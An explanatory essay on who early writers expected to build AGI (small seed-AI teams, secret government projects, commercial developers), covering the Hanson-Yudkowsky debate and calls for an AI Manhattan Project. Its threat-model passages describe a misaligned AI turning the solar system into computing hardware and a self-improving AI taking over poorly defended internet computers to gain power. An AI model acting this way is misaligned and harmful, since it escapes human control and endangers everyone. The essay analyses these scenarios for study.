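# Who was expected to build AGI: small teams, secret government projects and commercial developers

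## What "who builds AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some early writers on AGI expected a handful of programmers with one very good design to build it. Others expected a government to build it in secret, as the United States had built the atomic bomb. The systems closest to AGI today come from large companies that raise enormous sums to train them and sell access to them. The difference matters because many accounts of how an AI could take over the world assumed one kind of builder, and some of them may not apply to another.

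### The basic terms

A chess program that beats every human alive is not an AGI, because it can do nothing else. A system that could draft a contract, check the loads on a bridge and referee a biology paper, each about as well as someone who does that for a living, would be well on the way. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and separately to Shane Legg, who came up with it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. (Legg is one of the paper's authors, and the paper comes from Google DeepMind.)

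Definitions of AGI set different standards, so a builder could meet one well before another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning and long-term memory. It gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. It explicitly means human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could score 100% without knowing what a patent lawyer knows. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and report how many of them it beats on each of ten faculties.

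The developers trying to build AGI also help write the tests for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about Levels of AGI, a DeepMind framework that grades systems on performance and generality, with a separate scale for autonomy. The framework is public, but the choice of benchmarks and any certification remain tied to DeepMind.

A seed AI is a modest initial program built to improve its own design until it far exceeds human intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), an early and very specific plan for building one, described it as "initially dumber than human". Yudkowsky's best existing example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and circuit design. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, adds that the program rewrites its code without human intervention. By that standard,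 an AI that helps engineers write its successor is not a seed AI. The entry also confusingly classes the program as an AGI from the start, although a program of "minimal intelligence" becomes an AGI only if the self-improvement works.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard" one of weeks or hours. In a hard takeoff, a program might match a good engineer on Monday and outthink all of humanity by Friday, leaving no time to sell the earlier version. Takeoff can also be local to one project or spread over many. This distinction was a large part of the 2008 online debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

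A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Readers in the group discussed whether the first atomic bombs gave the United States such an advantage. One thought that the country could have used its monopoly to dominate the world; another doubted that losing a few cities would have stopped the Soviet Union. Grace commented that even if the country could have done it, any small group inside the project would have found it hard. The people who build a technology are therefore not necessarily the ones who hold the advantage it gives.

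The advantage is also relative to everyone else's position. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Very capable AI also does not automatically bring such an advantage. Grace imagines AI programs that together outperform the rest of humanity while different parties control the copies, so no single agent holds the lead. She thinks technologies usually turn out this way.

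In a misaligned takeover, an AI with goals its developers did not intend gains lasting control over humanity. The standard illustration is Yudkowsky's "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", a story he recalled first hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to settle a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. This kills everyone, although nobody in the story wanted power. If a general uses an obedient AI to seize a country, the danger is different because the AI is doing what its user intends.

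Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It excludes the calculation used to run the finished model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at full speed for a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, or nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true total would be lower. Because training compute is a total, a builder with a tenth of the chips could reach the same figure in a thousand days.

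### Five features of a builder

The builder is whoever develops the first AGI. Descriptions such as "a small secret team" and "a big company" each combine several facts that can vary separately.

The owner may be a state, a company or a private group such as a nonprofit. Ownership determines who can give orders and whose law applies, but it indicates little about the project's size.

Grace, following Bostrom, distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. For example, a board of six may control a project with ten thousand engineers. She adds that counting is more complicated when a company sells versions of its AI to many organisations, because its managers run the project but its customers decide what the copies are used for.

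Capital means money and what it buys, which for present-day AI is largely chips and the electricity to run them. Headcount is a poor guide to capital, because a tiny team may have a lot of computing power. The 1999 plan called for one or two full-time developers at the start and a couple of dozen staff later, but the final program was to run on rented supercomputers, for which Yudkowsky expected to need large-scale funding.

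Who owns a project does not determine how secret it is. The Apollo programme belonged to a state, but people could watch its launches on television. In the 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which spends millions on a set of tools that improve one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the real improvements to itself until it can "take over the world". Hanson meant the business plan to sound implausible, but a company can be as secretive as a weapons laboratory.

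The last feature is whether outsiders used weaker versions before AGI arrived. Iterative deployment means releasing gradually stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. Two other arrangements give narrower access than public release. Under restricted release, only selected organisations get access. Under internal deployment, the company uses a model itself, including for AI research, before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. A company can do all of these at once with different models.

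Yudkowsky's project changed its planned development method but kept the same goal and a small nonprofit as its owner. The 1999 plan called for volunteers everywhere to improve an open-source core, and for an industry of useful programming tools built on top of it. According to a note added after he and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000, the institute no longer planned to develop by an open-source method, an AI industry might be unnecessary, and "a private research team" would design the seed AI.

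His reason was that he had come to think a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so he had less need of outsiders. The features can vary separately, but they do affect one another. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an effect in the opposite direction. He argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because a technology is more useful when more people deploy it. A builder short of capital has another reason to sell.

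Splitting the builder up this way allows a fairly strict test. A takeover scenario depends on the builder if at least one of its steps fails when only the builder changes. If a step fails when a company replaces a government, it matters whether it fails because the owner changed or because the company had already sold a weaker version to millions of people.

### Secret what, and from whom?

A project can hide at least four things: that it exists, what its system can do, how the system works, and what people use it for.

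Grace reports Bostrom's view that authorities could probably monitor very large projects, but would struggle to trace a small one designed to be secret from the outset. Hiding what a system can do is much easier than hiding that a project exists. Even a well-known company can withhold the test results of a model it has not released.

How a system works comes down to its code and, for modern systems, its trained weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Yudkowsky described secrecy of roughly this kind to the journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He imagined a "Manhattan Project on an island somewhere" with salaries to match the top hedge funds, where researchers could work on AGI without their publications speeding up everyone else. The world could know all about the island and learn nothing from it.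 (He gave the idea roughly zero chance of happening.)

A project may keep its lead even if this kind of secret gets out. One reader of Grace's post asked why a rival with a copy of the code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might have computers the code wasn't written for, and might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Similarly, a rival that steals the weights of a very large model still needs the chips to run them.

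Use is the hardest of the four to judge in general, because some uses would reveal the AI and others would not. Another of Grace's readers imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI to trade with. He argued that competitors would notice the fund's winnings at once, and that investigators would then look for insider trading. A fund that used the same AI only to design better AI would have no such winnings for competitors to notice.

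These kinds of secrecy don't always occur together. The 1999 plan made the core code public, but Yudkowsky hoped to keep the program's purpose quiet. He hoped that politicians and television would take no interest, and that supercomputer vendors would "either believe or turn a blind eye" on the day the final program ran, though he doubted that the quiet would last.

A project can also be secret from the public, the legislature, rival developers or foreign states, and one of these groups may know about it when another does not. During the Second World War, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the American atomic bomb to Soviet intelligence, while most members of Congress, which was funding the bomb, did not know about it. Similarly, a company may show an unreleased model to a government agency under a confidentiality agreement while keeping it secret from rivals. Calling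 either project "secret" without saying from whom leaves out information that matters for oversight.

### Three pictures of the builder

*The small team with a seed AI.* A few people, or a few dozen, work in a startup, a nonprofit or no formal organisation. They have a design that others lack. They write a program that is not very clever, and it improves itself past human level in weeks or hours, on hardware they own or can rent. They need not release any products first, and the wider world may learn of the project only when it succeeds. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated a single seed AI as the default scenario, and held that the first such system to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

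In a *secret national project*, a government decides that AGI is a matter of national security and either starts a programme to build it before its rivals do or takes over a promising private one. In discussing project size, Bostrom allows that large powers might see an intelligence explosion coming and step in. Public money pays for the work, possibly on a scale no private group could match, and a great many people may take part, most of them knowing only their own piece. The project sells nothing and hides its progress, above all from foreign states and perhaps also from its own citizens and most of its legislators.

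*The company that scales up and sells.* A company trains a large model, sells access to it, and uses the revenue and the investment it attracts to train a larger one with more compute. Companies whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier developers. Each employs hundreds or thousands of people and spends amounts that only governments used to spend. It operates publicly but keeps its models' weights and much of its method private. Millions of people have used its weaker systems by the time it has a stronger one, though it may limit the stronger one to its own staff or a few customers.

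## A small team building a self-improving AI

The Singularity Institute meant to build the seed AI itself, and in 2006 it was still asking for money on its website to do so. Yudkowsky debated Hanson live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson and Yudkowsky print the transcript. In the debate, Yudkowsky said he expected a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day to gain some deep new insights, combine them with other people's published work, go down into its basement for a while, and create an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had taken from someone else because he loved it.

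An audience member asked whether such a team would release anything before it had the thing that was going to take over the world. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't, and that the basement would have no windows. He was joking, but he had just said that the institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. He also wanted to keep the team small because he thought progress came from finding very bright researchers and letting them work on the actual problem, without a progress report due in two years. He didn't think "warm bodies" or "warm computers" could replace them.

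Yudkowsky's picture of a small team building a self-improving AI was both a plan for his own institute and a warning about other teams. In 2008 he wrote that the default outcome was an AI built by people with shallow insights, who would get a program to improve itself without knowing what goals it would end up with. Hanson thought the chance of a small team succeeding was low, but that somebody ought to be working on the possibility and Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

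Put as premises, the case that a small project could outrun the world goes like this:

1. Good algorithms matter far more than hardware, so a team without much money can still run a powerful mind.
2. A few deep insights separate weak AI from strong AI, so a handful of people could find them.
3. What one project learns about improving its AI is of little use to other projects, so a lead stays where it is.
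4. A program that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, so a small lead becomes an enormous one.

In this scenario, a small team could build AGI because hardware is cheap and insights are scarce. Nobody catches up with the team because its AI's improvements compound and don't spread to other projects.

### A mind on a desktop computer

In a December 2008 comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky estimated how much computing power a human-level mind would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast in 1988 how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be, and had calculated that they would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was more or less right about the hardware but had probably overestimated what a mind needs. He suspected that one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human on an ordinary desktop of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from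 1996", and that something substantially smaller would be enough if a superintelligence designed the mind. He added that this was a very rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it.

Yudkowsky did have some reasons for this. He had come to think that the brain wasn't especially well designed, and that its slow neurons made it terribly inefficient. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, 20 million times as fast. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallelism was just a way around this limit, mostly looking up stored answers because there was no time to work them out. A correctly programmed computer wouldn't need to do this.

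Even if he was right, the estimate covers only the smallest machine that could run a mind once somebody knows how to write one, not the hardware the first successful builder will use. A team that only half understands what it is doing might need far more than the theoretical minimum, and in that case the first builder would have to be rich enough to buy it.

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered it possible that programmers with partial insight would use huge amounts of hardware to push a mind up to average human ability, while the mind itself couldn't handle AI theory. He thought this less likely but saw no effect that ruled it out, and he said that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. In a 2013 technical report, which the debate volume reprints, he similarly allowed that a large agency might run its AI on enormous hardware from the start. He found that case hard to analyse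 because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms.

He was much ruder about people who deliberately set out to build AI without understanding intelligence. In a 2008 post he listed their proposals. The first was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second, and run the most advanced neural networks on it. He compared such approaches to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He granted that the belief behind them wasn't necessarily false, and that copying the brain or re-running evolution would eventually work, given enough resources. With different numbers, the first proposal roughly describes how companies later built the most capable systems.

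Hanson said less about hardware, but his view was closer to what happened. After the 2011 debate, he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture accounted for only a small part of recent successes. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just won a television quiz.

### Ten insights, or a million details

Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that "probably about ten" discoveries stood between the AI of 2011 and human-level AI. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred.

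He reached this conclusion in two ways. First, by one calculation, evolution can add only about one bit of information per generation. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk, with some thirty thousand genes to specify the entire body. He reasoned that whatever makes the brain work must have a fairly small design, simpler than Windows Vista. Second, he took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science to see what was still missing, and guessed how many more insights of that size were needed. He admitted that the guess was intuitive and hard to quantify.

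A few minutes later, after Hanson had moved the argument from how many insights an AI needs to how many it would take for an ignorant box to outcompete the world, Yudkowsky said that "one or two" might be enough. He compared this to the step from chimpanzees to humans. The two lineages split around five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery, and their brains have nearly all the same areas. Yet no chimpanzee has contributed to science. A small change in brain architecture seems to have been enough to put humans far ahead of every other species.

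Hanson agreed that something had happened to humans, and thought it was probably language. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their knowledge accumulated, and most of our power now comes from it. He argued that if you gave some humans slightly better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of us would still beat them. He made the same point about cities. A new city in the desert could have much better roads and subways than New York, but hardly anyone would move there, because New York works because millions of people there do specific things.

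Hanson used "content" to mean anything in a mind that helps it direct its attention well, including facts, habits, strategies and hunches about which patterns matter. He thought most of what people call intelligence was a vast stock of such content. His best historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart ran a skilled team on that principle, and in 1968 they publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It is hard to imagine a team with better insights, yet it lost most of its funding and dispersed in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

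Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, which improved itself for a while and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English words in a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with some elementary logic and perhaps the ability to count.

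Even if Hanson was right about the importance of content, a small team might still succeed by having its AI read. Yudkowsky expected an AI built in a basement to get the information it needed from the internet, where people had already written most of it down. Content favours a large builder only if absorbing it takes a lot of resources. Hanson's argument depended on that further claim, and in 2011 neither man had much evidence for or against it.

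### Do improvements stay where they are made?

In 2008 AI researchers agreed on very little. Yudkowsky said that the designs he had seen at AGI conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine moving knowledge from one to another. Programs could share raw data, such as databases of chess games, but not what they had learned from it. He thought even two copies of the same program would struggle to share what they learned. If each saw an apple for the first time, it would form its own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, until the two programs' thoughts were in effect "written in a different language".

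Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to improvements in a program's code, because a program can change its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to a mind that runs on different code. Programs clever enough to understand each other's improvements could do AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to be under way by then. He also doubted Hanson's alternative, as he understood it, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and none is very general. He thought a program that could do biology research at a human level would need the machinery to learn other jobs too, just as a global economy that can manufacture toasters can also make light bulbs.

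Hanson thought he was looking at an immature industry. New technologies start out in a "dizzying variety of styles", and then people find out what works. There were once steam-powered cars, and a postal system that ran on pneumatic tubes. After a while the survivors settle on a common design, and someone who improves one version can sell the improvement to everybody. A loner who starts from scratch rarely beats a group that shares standards. In the 2011 debate Hanson gave programming languages as an example: the more users a language has, the more people there are to fix it. (Yudkowsky suspected that their hosts used a proprietary language. Someone in the audience corrected him: it was only esoteric.)

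In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead of the others. One was how "lumpy" the design is, meaning how much depends on a few crucial choices. One team may well be the first to have a single decisive idea, but if success takes sixty ideas, two rival teams may each have thirty that the other lacks, and both sets leak.

Hanson thought that a great deal of a small team's work would leak. A software firm that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that employees will take its secrets elsewhere, because it gains other firms' secrets in return. Yudkowsky replied that an organisation can keep secrets if it spends a bit more money, and gave the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, as his example. Hanson's summary of the debate drew a long discussion, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. One reader there liked the NSA example but pointed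 out that such an agency can get ahead and stay ahead because it is big and well funded, and a team in a basement is neither. Another reader thought that Hanson's arguments didn't apply to a state with a large share of the world's research resources.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if AIs shared their improvements and a whole economy of them took off together, humans would still be left behind, because biological brains can't install the upgrades. The premise that AIs don't share improvements therefore matters for which builder wins, but much less for whether people stay in control.

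### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky explained compounding with interest on a bond. If you spend the interest, the total you have collected grows in a straight line, y = mt. If you reinvest it, growth is proportional to what you already have, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. He argued that human technology already looks roughly exponential, even though the brains doing the research have stayed the same. If the research also improved the researcher, it would be strange for growth to stay exponential. As an illustration that he said not to take literally, he mentioned dy/dt = e^y, which starts from y = 0 and goes to infinity at t = 1.

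Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode. It fizzles out in an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When the compiler is run on itself, it gets faster once, by about 50%, and then can't improve any further. Eurisko managed a few rounds of self-improvement before it stopped. For an AI to improve at a steady pace that humans could follow, each improvement would have to make the next one easier by just the right amount, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. He therefore expected self-improvement to fizzle out in most early AIs and eventually to explode in one.

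Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it would need another fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more computing power legally. The program is no better than before, but it now has enough hardware for one improvement to lead to another, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. In this scenario, a team with little money would need only enough hardware for the slow part.

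Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the AI's growth took two years instead of a week. He calculated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years. Slower growth would make a small team more dependent on secrecy. Hanson answered that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

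Hanson also expected machines to make the economy grow much faster, possibly very soon after they became capable enough, but he saw no reason for that growth to happen inside a single machine. He said the rise of humans, farming and industry had each sped up growth by a factor of a hundred or so, and that the pioneers' advantage had varied a lot. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. Early farmers took over about half the territory, while neighbours who copied them or married them kept the rest. Edinburgh, an early home of the Industrial Revolution, prospered but did not take over the world. Hanson thought pioneers had come to depend more on other people's goods, and that their ideas had become easier for others to copy. He expected AI to continue the pattern.

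Hanson described one exception. A computer model of a scanned brain might fail completely until the last detail was right, and then suddenly work as well as a person. If computing was cheap by then, the first laboratory to succeed could run many copies before anyone else had one. Hanson thought this timing relatively unlikely, but he agreed that the scenario resembled what worried Yudkowsky. When an audience member pressed them, both also agreed that a faster passage from subhuman to superhuman AI made a local takeoff more likely, other things being equal. That leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about whether there is a sharp threshold and whether one team could cross it alone.

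Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that he expected one project to cross the threshold of intelligence much as the ancestors of humans had. A reader in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* used the same comparison to show how little a secret team might have to do by itself. If AI improved gradually and in public until everyone had programs about as capable as a chimpanzee, a secret team could build on that work and would only have to reach human level before anybody else did. One group might manage this if the step was as small for programmers as it was for evolution and the result was cheap to run.

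The audience at the Jane Street debate favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, apparently because more were undecided. Hanson said we probably couldn't learn much from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates. He concluded that one team was "quite unlikely" to find an innovation that took it from tiny to world domination within a few weeks.

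### Scoring the debate

Yudkowsky held some of his premises much more firmly than others. He flatly asserted that architecture matters most in a mind, that better software dominates better hardware, and that strong self-improvement would not settle into a comfortable, steady pace. The ten insights and the desktop computer were guesses, and he allowed that the builder might have enormous hardware instead. He described how AI projects handled sharing in 2008 and left it to others to argue that this would change. By 2013 he had conceded that chess programs had gained from borrowing each other's techniques.

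He hedged most of the claims that imply a small builder. He was surest about self-improvement, and a company with a hundred thousand chips could have a self-improving program as easily as a small team in a basement could.

In 2023 one reader reviewed the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and asked, for each forecast, whose followers would have been more surprised by what had happened since. The reader concluded that Hanson's followers would have been much more surprised about Cyc, because modern systems use nothing from it and do far more. The reader also gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI before brain emulation, although both men had been very unsure about dates.

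Yudkowsky's followers had the bigger surprise about hardware. The usual starting point for modern AI is AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Its code ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network, and the computing power behind leading systems then grew very quickly for years. Other readers disagreed about the surprise. One suggested that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented the modern methods if they had been given a warehouse of modern chips, but that they might also have got pretty far with just the modern papers. Another pointed out that a respectable language model now runs on a laptop. That is true, but laptop models are much weaker than the large ones, and somebody else has already paid to train them, an expense that a lone team building its own model would also have to meet.

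The scorer also judged Hanson right about sharing. AI developers settled on a common design, neural networks, and largely on one kind of network, the transformer. Improvements to the transformer help with text, speech and images. Developers can sometimes even merge two trained models by averaging their weights. Critics answered that this usually works only if the models began from the same partly trained network, and that developers mostly retrain from scratch. Developers can't simply transfer what one company's language model has learned to another company's model, although they can train one on text that the other has generated.

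Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about learned knowledge, which remains awkward to move between unrelated models. Hanson was right about methods, which matter more for whether a small team can keep its lead, because a rival who learns the team's method can train a model without needing the team's own.

Parts of the debate are hard to score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated skill mattered little. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. The large language models that came later are much less narrow, and they learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. This seems to support Hanson's emphasis on content, though the models do absorb it by reading, as Yudkowsky had said his AI would.

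The number of insights is just as hard to settle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements, which sounds like Hanson's view. One critic of the scoring replied that the transformer is a simple idea and that the main difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is a lot more computing power. Neither account gives much support to the idea of a small team building AGI in a basement, because hundreds of improvements take a large staff and that much computing power takes a lot of money.

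Overall, the scorer put Hanson slightly ahead but allowed that someone who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a draw. The scorer also complained that finding clear predictions in the 700 pages was painful.

Small teams still had defenders in 2022. One argued that OpenAI had employed only a few dozen people when it released GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that eight or nine good people with millions of dollars could probably build a leading system within two years. The following year someone counted about 290 names in the GPT-4 credits, including some lawyers and product managers. The defender accepted this as evidence against the view but still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the frontier.

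Yudkowsky's own account of where he went wrong differs from the scorer's. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He thought his mistake was not going far enough in his own direction, because GPT-3 had a simpler design than he would have expected for something so general. He accepted that the interesting results of the period had come from people using huge amounts of computing power, and that on short timelines the future would probably look similar. He attributed this to the cognitive limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. On that view, a human-level mind might still fit on an old desktop, but nobody has been clever enough to write it, and the first people to reach AGI may be those who can afford enough computing power to make up for that.

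## A secret national project

If computing power decides who reaches AGI first, a government is an obvious candidate. It can spend tax money on a project that will never earn a profit, and it can imprison people who leak its secrets. Some writers therefore expected a state to build AGI in secret, ahead of its rivals. They had to assume that governments would want AGI badly and could keep it from everyone else, but not that a mind could run on a desktop computer or that ten insights would be enough to build one.

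In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge explained why governments would find it hard to stay out of developing superhuman AI. Even if they were all terrified of it, he thought, work on it would continue. Advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge didn't predict that a government, or anyone else in particular, would be first. He thought that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers, and that the internet and its users might become superhumanly intelligent before any AI project did.

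Later writers argued about whether arms control could stop the race. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman wrote that some people wanted regulation to slow AI down, while others expected competition between countries to defeat regulation, much as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. He then looked at how AI differs from the nuclear case.

Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a state launching an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The state would use it to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then set the AI to improving itself. They worried more about the speed of research than about robot weapons, because a country whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. If AI made the leader's research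 twenty times faster, a rival six months behind would be ten years behind at the old pace of research, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely.

Shulman and Armstrong thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb requires rare materials and large special equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines all over a country. A government that secretly broke a treaty might also become too powerful for anyone to punish. They modelled the race as a game in which the risk of an accident depends on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, how much speed a competitor gains by taking risks, and how much the competitors care about safety. A reader commenting on the published abstract asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved thought, and mentioned IBM.

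Bostrom left the size of the winning project open in *Superintelligence*. As Grace summarises the chapter, a project that reaches superintelligence by a route other than AI probably has to be big, but an AI project could be quite small if most of the necessary ideas were already public and only had to be combined. States might take over the leading project, but they might also miss it, partly because firms and academics would resist having their research treated as dangerous.

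One of Grace's readers inferred from the chapter that a government afraid of AI may find it easier to seize the leading project, or outpace everyone, than to stop the research, because large projects are easy to find and small secret ones are not. Another reader noted that in 2014 states seemed uninterested but might have been pretending.

### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers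 to move to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner expected the change to come suddenly, as it had with Covid. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also knew that the atomic project had started badly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

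The project he predicted wouldn't necessarily put researchers on the government payroll. He thought it might look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or like a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the state. He said his main claim was about what would happen, not whether it was good, although he thought the alternatives were worse.

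In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) quotes the recommendation in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, along with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department later posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The wartime project was secret, but the officials who used its name on social media seem to have been thinking more of its urgency and spending.

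The most detailed case for a closed project came from the consultancy Gladstone AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than a hundred people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab" because someone was probably spying on everything they did. Harris and Harris thought China might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government did, because American agencies don't spy on American companies.

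Much of this is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the report redacts some passages. The report does cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Such cases show that spies and thieves target AI labs and sometimes succeed, but not that every lab is compromised.

Put together, the argument for a secret national project goes like this:

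1. Governments will recognise, before anyone has built AGI, that it would decide military competition.
2. They will be able to take control of its development, by building it themselves or by taking over a company.
3. Secrecy will help them to get ahead and stay ahead.
4. A closed state project will therefore carry out the final stage of development, whoever did the earlier work.

### Would governments see AGI as a weapon?

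Hanson reportedly thought that governments would be too stupid to notice early AI or brain emulation and realise what it was about to do. Someone who had followed his debate with Yudkowsky replied that the NSA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, exist to notice such things. The critic's view has held up better, since governments had certainly noticed AI by the time a congressional commission recommended racing for it.

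A state might notice the technology too late to take control of it. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk listed cases in which a state would fail to nationalise private AI. In one, AI improves so fast that nobody realises what is coming. In another, the developers stay hidden for long enough. Readers of Aschenbrenner suggested that by the time an AI first really frightened governments, many companies might already have the chips and methods to copy it. But if AI could do ordinary jobs for several years before it could do AI research, governments would have time to take control of the large computers.

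A government could also think AI very important and still leave it to companies. One critic accepted Aschenbrenner's forecasts of spending and capability, and agreed that AI would be essential to military power, but pointed out that the same was true of electricity. No tank factory works without electricity, yet nobody started a secret national project to control it. Armies also depend on steel, computers and the internet, and buy them from companies that sell to everyone. The government guards the last few steps of making a weapon, so a spy who learns how a power station works still can't build a B-2 bomber.

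On this view, nuclear weapons are an unusual case because the state controls so much of the supply chain. AI would be more like electricity if a general model needed a lot of secret data and special tools before an army could use it. Another reader answered that the extra tools were easy to build, and that a few engineers at his startup had made good ones in a few months. He said the hard part was making the chips and training the model, much as the hard part of making a bomb is enriching the uranium, and that a thief who stole a finished model would skip that work.

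I expect the answer to this dispute to depend on the model, and a government should too, because a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself is close to a finished weapon, but one that only helps an analyst write reports isn't.

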